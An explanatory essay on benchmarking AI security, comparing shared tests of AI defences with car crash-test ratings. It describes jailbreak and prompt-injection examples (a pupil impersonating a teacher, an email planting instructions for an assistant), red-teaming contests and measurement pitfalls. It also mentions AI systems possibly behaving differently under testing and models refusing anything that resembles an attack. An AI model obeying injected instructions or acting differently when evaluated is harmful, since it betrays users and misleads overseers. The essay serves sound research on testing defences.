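# Crash-test-style benchmarks for AI security and the case for shared testbeds

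## The argument for shared tests of AI defences

AI security is the resistance of an AI system to people who deliberately try to make it misbehave. Most of these systems are large language models, which read and write text, and the chatbots and agents that companies build on them. Agents can open web pages, send email or run code on a user's behalf. Developers train the models to refuse some requests, and they add filters and monitors around them. Each of these measures is a defence. Attackers have found ways past many defences, and a buyer or regulator who wants to know how well a particular one works often has little evidence beyond the seller's claims.

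Some researchers, insurers and standards groups think AI defences should be tested more the way cars are, with a testing body that crashes every model in the same way and publishes the results. They want one public procedure, run by someone other than the defence's maker.

### Security, safety and two kinds of attack

People often use "AI safety" and "AI security" interchangeably, but *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates them by intent: safety concerns accidental harm and security concerns deliberate harm. Its example is a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which Bob recomputes when the message arrives. If the numbers differ, the message was damaged. But an attacker who rewrites the message can also compute a new checksum to match, so Alice needs a code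 that depends on a secret key to detect deliberate changes. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that usage varies, and the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use as a safety matter.

A system can do well on safety and badly on security. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, tested 39 text models with plain hazardous requests and then with the same requests in the form of attacks. It reported in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* that 35 of the 39 got a lower safety grade under attack. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison on eight models that anyone can download, and the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack. But three of the eight gave fewer unsafe replies when attacked. One explanation the team offers is that these models refuse anything that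 looks like an attack, whatever it asks for.

Two kinds of attack matter most here. Suppose a school buys an AI maths tutor that its developer has set to give hints but never final answers. A pupil claims to be the teacher preparing the answer key, and the tutor gives her the answers. Her message is a jailbreak, which is user input crafted to make a model do what its developer has set it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks.

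Now suppose a man asks his email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One of them, from a stranger, contains a line telling any AI that reads it to end its summary with a pancake recipe, and the assistant does so. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system reads and the system then follows them. Unlike the pupil, who attacked the tutor herself, the man did nothing wrong, and the stranger never had access to his assistant. An attacker might use the same method to ask for his passwords.

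People often confuse the two terms. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a glossary and taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the email case "indirect prompt injection", and a NIST research blog also calls it "agent hijacking".

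### How people test defences

Every test of a defence assumes an attacker, and a threat model states who that attacker is, what they want, what they know and what resources they have. For the maths tutor, the attacker could be a bored pupil with ten minutes and a keyboard, or a firm of engineers with a month and a copy of the model. A defence that stops the pupil may fail against the engineers within a day. Maple and colleagues assume an attacker who can send a single text message and read the reply, but cannot see inside the system.

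Red teaming is an organised attempt to find a system's flaws by acting as an attacker. It can take the form of a small team of specialists, an automated program, or a public contest. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, though far more often against some than others.

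Testers usually summarise such attempts as an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker's goal is met. Having two ways to calculate the rate causes a good deal of trouble. The person or program that decides whether each attack worked is called the grader.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that different systems' scores are comparable. A testbed is a shared environment, with tasks, tools and scoring, where anyone can try out attacks and defences. AgentDojo, for example, lets researchers run prompt injections against simulated agents. A leaderboard is a published ranking of systems by their benchmark scores. The research nonprofit FAR.AI launched one in July 2026 that ranks models by what an attacker using its own toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Introducing the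 AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that $58 was enough to find an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one at more than $14,000.

### Two companies, both at 99%

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, each sell an email assistant, and each announces that its defence "blocks 99% of attacks". Both report their results honestly, and in both tests the attacker tried to make the assistant forward a private message to an outsider.

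| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | New, by specialists who had studied the defence | Old, from a public list |
| Tasks attacked | 1,000 | 100 |
| Tries per task | One | Up to 100 |
| What the grader counts as a success | The assistant takes any step towards forwarding the message | The message actually reaches the outsider |
| Successes | 10 | 1 |

The number of tries matters because a language model's replies vary at random, and an attack that fails once may work when repeated. Alder's defence failed once in every hundred tries. If each try had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made a hundred tries at one task would get through with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. By Birch's way of counting, Alder's product would then block only 37% of attacks. On the same assumption, Birch's single loss in a hundred tasks implies roughly one success in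 10,000 tries, a hundredth of Alder's rate.

But Birch tested its assistant with old attacks, which its engineers may well have seen and patched against, and did not count cases in which the assistant partly complied. Alder had specialists attack its assistant and counted every slip. Because the tests differed, the two figures don't show which assistant is harder to break, however precisely they are reported. Finding out would require putting both assistants through the same test.

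Published research has the same problem. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreaking method and 31% for an older one. The researchers had generated 392 replies to each harmful request with the first method and picked the most promising, but generated only one reply per request with the older method. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small version of Meta's Llama 2, 50 times each, with no jailbreak and at a setting that makes replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had a success rate of 88% on that model, though with a different grader.

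The requests themselves can be flawed. One of those 160 was for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that gave the tips would have lost a point for security, though no sensible reading of a company's rules would forbid it to answer.

The measured success rate of an attack also depends on the grader. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automated graders identical replies from two Llama models under attack. On the 520 replies from Llama 3, one grader found a success rate of 1.9% and another found 7.7%; the first author, labelling by hand, found 5.0%. The grader that found 1.9% rated Llama 3 as sturdier than Llama 2, though that gap could be chance, while the one that found 7.7% rated it as weaker. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, 23 of which gave no definition of harm.

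Vassilev and colleagues call results in this field "routinely incomparable" and blame a lack of reliable benchmarks. Anthropic made a similar complaint when it put Claude Fable 5 back into service in mid-2026. It noted that the industry had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, and it proposed a five-level scale. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also working on a standard benchmark with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others.

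### The argument in four premises

The case for shared testing goes further than a wish for tidier numbers. Its advocates rarely set it out in full, but it comes to this:

1. A fixed common procedure can give a score that tracks resistance to real attackers.
2. A seller's own score cannot do this job unless others can repeat it.
3. Common scores let a field see which defences work, and so improve faster.
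4. Published, comparable scores change what companies ship.

Therefore AI security needs shared, public, independently run tests.

The word "tracks" matters in premise 1 because advocates need only a score that ranks systems roughly by how hard real attackers would find them to break, not one that gives the exact odds of a break-in. FAR.AI makes a similarly limited claim for its leaderboard, which it describes as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A bad result shows that a model is weak, but a good one shows only that it withstood the attacks FAR.AI ran.

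Premise 2 is that a company which picks the attacks, the grader and the number of tries has too much freedom to arrive at 99%, and that outsiders cannot tell how much of that freedom it used. This does not mean that sellers lie, and Alder and Birch told the truth. FAR.AI observes that developers have tended to describe their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor, which does not show how it compares with other developers' models. Maple and colleagues want verification to rest on preserved evidence and independent review rather than on the developer's word alone.

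Premise 3 concerns researchers rather than buyers. *Toward Meaningful Progress in Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* (2025) contrasts work on language models with earlier work on attacks against image classifiers, which had clear objectives and standard datasets. Without these, according to the paper, the field risks "treading water", with researchers putting great effort into improvised defences that soon fail and leave nothing to build on.

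Premise 4 is about incentives. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists purchasers, standards bodies and policymakers among the groups its benchmarks should serve. FAR.AI suggests that governments could refuse to buy models that fall below a minimum standard, and it hopes that public rankings will make developers compete on security.

Premises 3 and 4 depend on premise 1. If the score does not reflect how well a defence actually resists attacks, researchers who try to raise it will get better at the wrong thing, and buyers who trust it will choose badly.

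Critics object to different parts of the argument. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (2026), a machine-learning security research group, rejects premise 1 and holds that no meter for AI security exists. A passage in Schneier's *On AI Security* instead favours standards for how companies build their software. Other critics support measurement but object to the word "fixed" in premise 1 because, as a speaker in FAR.AI's *Current State of AI Agent Security* put it, existing benchmarks use attacks that do not adapt to the defence being tested.

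Maple and colleagues qualify premise 2 rather than reject it. They favour outside review but show their attack prompts only to authorised reviewers, because publishing the prompts would help attackers and let developers train for the test. Some researchers doubt premise 3 because they think current benchmarks steer the field in the wrong direction. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) provides an example, a simple filter that gets perfect security scores on the public benchmarks even though a stronger attack can get past it.

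One objection to premise 4 is that companies often fail to adopt existing fixes because of cost, difficulty integrating them, or a shortage of staff, as Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Security Priorities*. They still rank specifications for top-tier red teaming second among the most cost-effective steps the field could take. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells red teaming, and they disclose that the firm could profit if others took their advice.

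## How car crash tests work and what they changed

A new car goes through two kinds of crash test. Governments set minimum standards that a car must meet before it can go on sale, and separate programmes publish ratings that show buyers how far a car exceeds them. People who advocate crash testing as a model for AI mostly mean the ratings.

The first federal standards in the United States took effect in 1968. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) released its first rating results ten years later, according to *Vehicle Safety Ratings* (2019), a guide from the American motoring association AAA. NHTSA drove cars into a solid wall at 35 mph, while the legal test used 30 mph. Crash energy rises with the square of the speed, so the cars had to absorb 36% more energy than in the legal test. A car that did badly could stay on sale, but buyers could see the result. Since 2006,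 makers have had to print NHTSA's ratings on the window stickers of new cars.

Three American insurance associations founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959, and it began its own crash ratings in 1995. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) followed in 1997. A car that merely meets Europe's legal requirements gets no stars from Euro NCAP, according to *How does Euro NCAP contribute to road safety* by SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute.

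The three programmes are funded differently. Taxpayers fund NHTSA. Insurers, who pay out less when fewer people are hurt, have given IIHS and its sister institute about $600 million over the years. Each of Euro NCAP's member organisations sponsors at least one test a year, and carmakers can also sponsor tests of their own models. Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing* states that the procedure is the same whoever pays.

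### One test from start to finish

IIHS introduced its side test in 2003. IIHS and NHTSA buy their test cars from dealers so that manufacturers can't send specially prepared ones. Euro NCAP buys some cars anonymously from dealers and takes others from the factory or picks them at random from production.

IIHS designed its side test to show what happens when an SUV or a pickup hits a car. A 3,300-pound trolley hits a stationary car squarely on the driver's side at 31 mph. The trolley's front is a crushable barrier about as tall as the front of an SUV. NHTSA already ran a side test, but its barrier dated from the early 1980s, when most vehicles on American roads were cars, and it was too low to hit a dummy's head.

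Two dummies, each the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old, sit in the driver's seat and the seat behind it. Sensors record the forces on the head, neck, chest, abdomen, pelvis and thigh. Technicians smear greasepaint on the dummies' heads before the crash and then check where it ended up. Paint on the airbag shows that it cushioned the head, while paint on the barrier shows that the head touched it, even if the contact was too light for the sensors to record much. IIHS counts near misses because a slightly taller person, or one sitting differently, might have hit the barrier hard. Engineers also measure how far the crash pushed in the B-pillar, the post between the front and rear doors.

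The engineers then grade the car's structure and, for each dummy, the four other items in the table below. Each grade carries penalty points, which Teoh and Lund, in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, list as follows:

| | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Head protection | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Head and neck injury | 0 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
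| Torso injury | 0 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Pelvis and leg injury | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| **Total for the overall rating** | 0–6 | 8–20 | 22–32 | 34 or more |

For example, a car with an acceptable grade for structure, a marginal grade for the driver's torso, and good grades for everything else gets 12 penalty points, so its overall rating is acceptable. The one exception to adding up the points is that a car with a poor grade for the torso or the head and neck of either dummy can't be rated higher than marginal overall, even if it has no other penalty points.

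IIHS publishes the overall rating on its website, with the grades and measurements behind it. Buyers can compare side ratings across cars of all sizes because the same trolley hits each car at the same speed. IIHS warns against comparing frontal ratings between cars of different weights, because in a frontal test the car itself is moving, so the crash is more severe for a heavier car.

Carmakers run some of the tests behind IIHS ratings, even though IIHS is a famous example of independent testing. For some tests, IIHS accepts data from the manufacturer, who must follow IIHS's procedure and hand over video, measurements of the damage and the dummies' readings. IIHS engineers still assign the rating, and they occasionally retest a car to check the manufacturer's results. IIHS also carries a rating over from year to year if the car hasn't changed in a way that matters.

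### Whether better-rated cars protect people better

A rating describes what happened to dummies in a laboratory. To find out whether side ratings reflect what happens to drivers on the road, Teoh and Lund, who worked at IIHS, studied 72 groups of vehicles that had them. All had standard side airbags for the head and torso, so having airbags could not explain any difference in death rates. They took driver deaths from a federal record of every fatal crash on American public roads between 2000 and 2009 and divided them by the estimated number of drivers involved in crashes on the left side, where the driver sits.

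Per 100,000 such crashes, 347 drivers died in vehicles rated poor and 92 in vehicles rated good. After adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, Teoh and Lund found that drivers of vehicles rated good were still 70% less likely to die than drivers of those rated poor. The reduction was 64% for vehicles rated acceptable and 49% for those rated marginal.

That is a large effect, but some of it may come from the drivers. Careful people may be more likely to buy cars with good ratings, and age and sex only partly capture how someone drives. Vehicles with good side ratings also had 65% fewer deaths per registered vehicle in rear crashes, which the side test doesn't measure. Teoh and Lund suggest that a stronger passenger compartment helps in every kind of crash. This is plausible because the structure grade predicted deaths better than any of the dummy measurements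 did. But safer drivers would produce a similar pattern, and the rear-crash figures don't adjust for who was driving.

Some crash test ratings predict real-world deaths better than others. IIHS reports that in a head-on crash between similar vehicles, drivers of models rated good in its original frontal test were 46% less likely to die than drivers of models rated poor. In 2012, IIHS added a harder frontal test, in which only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, found that a good rating in that test was associated with only a 12% lower risk of death in frontal crashes.

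European researchers have often used a neater method, comparing the two drivers in the same crash. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks*, applied it to Swedish police reports from 1994 to 2000. In 267 crashes involving a three-star car, at least one driver was killed or severely injured. The three-star car's driver was a victim in 127 of these crashes, and the other driver in 208. Dividing the first number by the second gives a relative risk of 0.61. For two-star cars the figures were 135 and 146, a relative risk of 0.92.

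Three-star cars were also heavier on average, and people in the heavier car usually fare better in a collision. After adjusting for this, Lie and Tingvall found that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating. They found no such difference for minor injuries. They also warned that their result doesn't prove that stars predict safety on the road, especially for a single model. A company that takes safety seriously will tend to make cars that do well both in the test and on the road, but a car designed only for the test might not do well on the road.

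A later study with far more data found a similar result. In *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*, Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues analysed 202,360 Swedish two-car crashes. The risk of death was 40% lower (±16 percentage points) in five-star cars than in two-star cars, and the risk of permanent impairment was 42% lower.

Pastor's *Paired-Comparison Study* treated each frontal crash between two rated cars in Germany as a contest, won by the car whose driver was less badly hurt. A four-star car beat a one-star car of the same weight about 70% of the time. But weight mattered even more. A four-star car weighing 1,500 kg had only an even chance against a one-star car weighing 2,000 kg. In British data on 1,259 front-seat occupants in crashes much like Euro NCAP's frontal test, those in better-rated cars had no significantly lower risk of death or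 severe injury, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit.

On balance, the ratings predict who gets hurt. They are more accurate for some kinds of crash than for others, and for groups of cars than for any one model.

### The launch of Euro NCAP

By the mid-1990s most people in Europe wore seat belts, but they still suffered serious injuries because their cars collapsed around them. Carmakers initially resisted tougher legal tests, according to The AA's *Euro NCAP crash tests*. The AA, a British motoring association, helped found Euro NCAP to get around this resistance.

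Euro NCAP published its first results, for seven small cars, in February 1997. The Ford Fiesta got three stars out of a possible four, and the Rover 100 got one. Sales of the Rover 100 collapsed, and Rover withdrew it six months later, as Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20* recounts.

Manufacturers attacked the tests and the rating system, saying that the criteria were so severe that no car could ever earn four stars and that cars would have to be built "like battering rams" to pass, according to The AA's *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017). The objection was serious because, if no affordable car could do well, buyers would have learned very little from the stars and manufacturers would have had nothing to aim for.

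In July 1997 the Volvo S40 got four stars. It can't have been designed in response to the ratings, which had first appeared only five months earlier, but it showed that the manufacturers had been wrong about what was possible. Euro NCAP later added a fifth star, and in June 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to get all five. According to the European Commission, some people then suggested that a small car couldn't get five stars, until the Renault Modus did in 2004.

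By then, manufacturers had "started to compete over whose cars would gain five-star ratings", recalls Matthew Avery, who has worked with Euro NCAP since it began, in What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*. Manufacturers now help develop new tests, and about 90% of new cars sold in Europe have a current rating.

### When every car gets top marks

A crash test rating helps buyers compare cars only if the cars score differently. Of the vehicles in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's (IIHS) side test, 17% earned a good rating in 2003 and all of them did in 2010. Most vehicles were rated marginal or poor when IIHS introduced its original frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, but every current vehicle gets a good rating.

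Cars with the same top rating can still differ in ways that matter. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests and real-world driver death risk* examined the measurements behind the grades. On most of these measurements, at least three-quarters of the vehicles already rated good, so the grades no longer separated most of them. The measurements still predicted deaths, however. Each 10 cm reduction in how far the B-pillar moved inwards was associated with a 30% lower risk of death for the driver.

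Testing bodies have mostly responded by making the tests harder. IIHS found that most people who died in side crashes in vehicles rated good had been in a more severe crash than the one it simulated. In 2021 it raised the trolley's weight to 4,200 pounds and its speed to 37 mph, increasing the energy by 82%. IIHS had also added a harder frontal test in 2012, after investigating how people were being killed in vehicles that had done well in the first one. But it dropped its roof strength test when virtually every vehicle had a good rating and the law had become nearly as strict.

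Euro NCAP updates its requirements every three years. In 2009 it also replaced its whole rating scheme, partly out of concern that manufacturers were designing only for adult occupants and neglecting children and pedestrians. NHTSA has moved more slowly. It toughened its ratings in 2010, announced another major update in 2015 and was still collecting comments on it in late 2018.

These changes make it harder for buyers to compare ratings across years, because a five-star car from 2008 and one from 2018 passed different tests. The AA advises people to compare ratings only between cars from the same era.

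### The untested side

In IIHS's harder frontal test, the front corner of the car hits a barrier, and the impact misses most of the structure designed to absorb a crash. For the first few years, IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side because every car has a driver but not always a passenger. Manufacturers responded quickly. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and that nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

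To find out whether passengers had benefited too, IIHS crashed seven small SUVs on the passenger's side, all of which had a good rating on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the 2015 Toyota RAV4, poor. The passenger's side of the RAV4 caved in by up to 13 inches more than the driver's side had, and its door came open. In the Nissan Rogue the difference was 10 inches.

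The RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the driver and passenger sides once engineers removed the bumper covers. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked the same on both sides, but they also gave way much more on the passenger side. IIHS thinks their makers probably used stronger or thicker material only on the driver side, a difference that wouldn't have been visible.

David Zuby, IIHS's chief research officer, said the institute had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles sooner, so doing so wasn't cheating. But they had little reason to go on to the passenger's side, because only IIHS ran the harder test. By contrast, the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V both did well when IIHS crashed them on the passenger's side in its older frontal test. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the right-hand side of the car, so a model sold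 worldwide has to be strong on both sides.

IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reported that none of the midsize cars in the first batch had a poor or marginal structure. Most vehicles now get a good rating on the passenger side too.

IIHS's original frontal test had a dummy only in the driver's seat, and protection for people in the back fell behind. IIHS added a rear dummy in 2022. Its *2026 Toyota RAV4 Plug-In Hybrid* reports good grades for the car's structure and every measure of driver safety. But the car's overall rating in the updated test is only marginal, because the seat belt and airbags controlled the rear dummy's movement poorly.

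### Whether the ratings made cars safer

Kullgren and colleagues found that the risk of serious or fatal injury was 58% lower in car models launched in 2015–2018 than in those launched in 1980–1984. It is harder to tell how much of this reduction the ratings caused, because over the same period governments tightened the law and manufacturers added airbags and electronic stability control, which helps prevent skidding.

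The most ambitious answer comes from IIHS itself. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate that improvements made in response to its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. For each test they asked how many more people would have died if the share of vehicles with a good rating had stayed where it started. If *D* is the number of deaths in a year, *G* the share of rated vehicles that are good, *G*<sub>0</sub> that share at the start, and *E* the fraction by which the death rate is lower in good vehicles than in the rest, then:

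lives saved = *D* × *E* × (*G* − *G*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − *E* × *G*)

Suppose good vehicles have half the death rate of the others, their share has risen from 20% to 80%, and 600 people died this year. If the share had stayed at 20%, 900 people would have died, so the formula gives 300 lives saved.

The formula takes no account of why the share rose, so if manufacturers would have strengthened their cars anyway, the ratings saved fewer people than the formula implies. Schumacher and colleagues try to deal with this by comparing only vehicles that already had airbags and, once federal rules for them were out, side airbags and stability control. They also argue from timing. NHTSA's side test, for example, began several years before IIHS's, so it had already had a chance to influence designs. NHTSA was more cautious in its own estimate of lives saved by vehicle safety improvements. It credited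 a testing programme with saving lives only in the first few years of its ratings, because after that it couldn't separate the effect of testing from improvements it had already counted.

Some critics doubt that NHTSA's frontal ratings have done much good since the early years. Forces on the dummies' heads fell sharply between cars from about 1980 and those from about 1990, but later reductions were too small to be statistically clear. In real frontal crashes, 1.7% of belted drivers in pre-1990 models were seriously injured or killed, compared with 1.4% in models from 2010 to 2021, a difference within the margin of error. These critics argue that manufacturers have been tuning seat belts and airbags for one severe crash, while most serious injuries happen in milder ones.

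The lopsided SUVs are better evidence of cause than any of these totals. Tighter laws or a general improvement in engineering would not have strengthened only the side of the car that IIHS was testing. So manufacturers do redesign cars to get better ratings. How many lives a redesign saves depends on the test. Schumacher and colleagues credit the side test with saving about 18,000 lives and the much newer passenger-side frontal test with saving fewer than 200.

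Crash testing worked best under these conditions:

- The testing body chose the car and assigned the rating, whoever paid for the test.
- Every car went through the same published procedure.
- The test resembled crashes that kill people, and researchers could check the ratings against records of real deaths.
- The dangers changed slowly. SUVs made the old barriers unrealistic, but over decades.
- Manufacturers knew how to build a better car, and a bad rating could cost them sales.
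- The testing body made the test harder when most cars did well, and extended it when protection lagged in places it had not covered.

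## How far the crash-test comparison carries over to AI security

People have compared AI testing with crash testing since at least 2023, for various purposes. Many were thinking of AI safety in general rather than attackers.

### Who has made the comparison

Chen and Das (2023), both at IBM, argued in *AI Maintenance* that AI models need regular inspection and repair, as cars do. They wanted models to cope with hostile inputs as well as unfamiliar ones. But their counterpart to a collision test was an internal assessment, in which the developer would test its own model.

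Later that year, in *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed an independent testing body modelled on IIHS. He worried that AI companies knew far more about their models than potential regulators did. OpenAI, for example, had released ChatGPT without disclosing useful details of its design or training data. His consortium would keep devising new tests and publish the results.

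Frazier drew three lessons from IIHS: it changes its tests as cars change, it employs experts, and carmakers don't fund it, so it can contradict them. When manufacturers advertised their 1972 models as safer than earlier ones, IIHS put both through the same tests and found that the new cars cost more to repair. Frazier wanted the consortium to measure what AI models can do and what risks they pose to society, but he did not discuss how well the models resist attack.

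IQT Labs (2023), part of a nonprofit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, proposed a "Consumer Reports" for AI models. It thought buyers would want to know several things about a model, including how well it resists attack.

Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons, made the comparison in December 2024 when the consortium launched AILuminate, its benchmark of hazardous requests. According to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks*, Mattson said careful measurement and standards had made cars and aircraft as reliable as they are. He said the benchmark covered "product safety", meaning hazards to users or from them. That includes malicious users, but the benchmark sent each request once and did not disguise it. MLCommons later built a jailbreak benchmark that used AILuminate as the baseline for text models.

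Rune Kvist used the comparison to make a different point, about who does the testing. He runs the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which offers insurance and audits for AI agents. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies," he told Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* Kvist overstated the case, because carmakers run some of the tests behind IIHS ratings. AIUC's auditors try to make agents leak data or act dangerously, so its version of crash testing does cover attacks.

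In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist also credit IIHS with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. IIHS didn't start its crash ratings until 1995, so the ratings can explain very little of that fall.

In May 2026 Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that reviews films, games and apps for parents, launched a Youth AI Safety Institute "modeled on independent crash-test ratings". Reed (2026), in *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?*, promised it would test chatbots "as rigorously as we crash-test cars". The institute has $20 million a year, according to Duffy's *Child safety lab launching 'independent crash testing' for AI tools*. Its funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, which Common Sense Media says have no influence over the results. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct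 AI risk assessments* describes tests that imitate how young people use AI. A lonely teenager who asks a chatbot for advice isn't attacking it, so these tests mostly concern safety rather than security.

### The argument, and who picks the car

Crash ratings could predict who would get hurt and change how companies built cars because certain conditions held. The argument for public ratings of AI defences is that they should work too, because AI security meets those conditions or could. The history of crash testing supports the claim about cars, but each condition still has to be checked for AI.

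One condition was that the testing body chose the car and assigned the rating. IIHS can buy a car from a dealer without asking the manufacturer. Someone testing an AI product can likewise open an ordinary account and attack what the public uses, but developers have to agree to any testing of a model before its release. One person interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side", and blamed this for short testing periods and limited access. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid questions about the evaluators' independence.

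The technology does not prevent outsiders from testing AI systems. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) proposes legal protection for outsiders who look for flaws in these systems and a channel for reporting them, as already exists for ordinary software.

### A barrier that learns

Every car also went through the same published procedure. This is harder to copy, because a wall doesn't learn and an attacker does.

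Suppose IIHS examined each car's structure and ran simulated crashes before the test, then placed the barrier wherever the car was weakest. It would have hit the 2015 RAV4 on the passenger's side.

Suppose a barrier can hit a car at 50 different points, and the car fails at only one of them. If testers choose a point at random, the car will pass 98% of the time. If they can wreck 50 copies of the car, hitting each at a different point, they will always find the weak one. The manufacturer could truthfully say that 98% of the points are strong, but strengthening those points further would not stop the car from failing the second test.

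The learning barrier hits each car in a different place, so the ratings no longer measure how different cars respond to the same blow. For the test to be fair, the testing body would have to give the barrier the same amount of time and the same number of copies of each car. A pass would mean only that this barrier had found no weak point within those limits, and next year's barrier might find one.

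Unlike a crash, an attacker who found a weak spot in one car would try the same spot on another with the same chassis. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that attacks often transfer between AI models that share structure, so an attacker who gets past one can get past the others. Many companies build their products on the same few models.

Security engineers have long drawn this distinction. In his foreword to Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, Schneier contrasts "Murphy's computer", where things go wrong at random, with "Satan's computer", where an intelligent opponent makes them go wrong at the worst possible moment. An ordinary crash test resembles the first case. *An NCAP-like Safety Indicator for Self-Driving Cars* (2021) comes somewhat closer to the second by testing a car against an adversary, such as a pedestrian or another car, that can crash into it. The proposal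 uses simulation as well as physical trials because testers could afford only a few physical trials.

A standard test is still possible under this thought experiment. A testing body can fix the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget, and the rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded. But if it also fixes the attacks themselves, they can't adapt to the defense, and the test is again like crashing a car into an ordinary wall.

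The tested product may adapt too. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that AI systems may also behave differently when tested.

### What one result says about the next case

Crash tests resembled real crashes closely enough for their results to apply on the road. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that AI test results can't be applied to real use in the same way. If a car withstands a crash at 100 km/h, engineers expect it to withstand one at any lower speed, because they know how speed and structure affect the outcome. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a language model refuses one request and grants another, so a good benchmark result guarantees nothing about requests outside the benchmark.

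To show how fragile the results are, Stanovsky and colleagues presented 160 dangerous requests from a public benchmark in 20 ways each. They changed details such as capital letters, punctuation and the wording of the instructions, but not the request itself. They tested every version on 11 models, producing 35,200 replies. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 points out of 100 depending on the version, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20.

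These changes were arbitrary, whereas an attacker would keep trying changes until one worked, so the experiment probably understates the problem for security. But the models were fairly small and publicly downloadable, and the leading commercial systems may be less affected by such changes.

Crash physics also supports fewer inferences than the 100 km/h example suggests. Nobody could infer the strength of a car's passenger side from a test on the driver's side. AI tests, for their part, do support one inference like the one about speed. If a defence withstands $14,000 worth of a particular automated attack, it has also withstood the first $1,000 worth. But that result doesn't show whether the defence would withstand a different attack.

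A rough ranking may also hold despite the variation. If one model scores 95 and another 60, a swing of five points doesn't change their order. Testers could phrase each request in many ways and publish the worst result along with the average.

A more serious gap is the lack of real-world records. Teoh and Lund could check side ratings against records of real deaths, but there is no comparably complete record of attacks on AI systems. Someone whose email assistant gives away his passwords may never learn how the thief got them. Until someone collects better records, no one will know whether products with good AI security ratings suffer fewer break-ins, even if the ratings are precise and repeatable.

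### Products that change after the test

A security rating for an AI model may be out of date within a month because the version tested may no longer be available. A car stays much as the factory built it, and the dangers on the road changed over decades. Developers run many AI models on their own computers and can change them for all customers overnight. Duffy notes that models often gain new capabilities, and perhaps new risks, every week or month.

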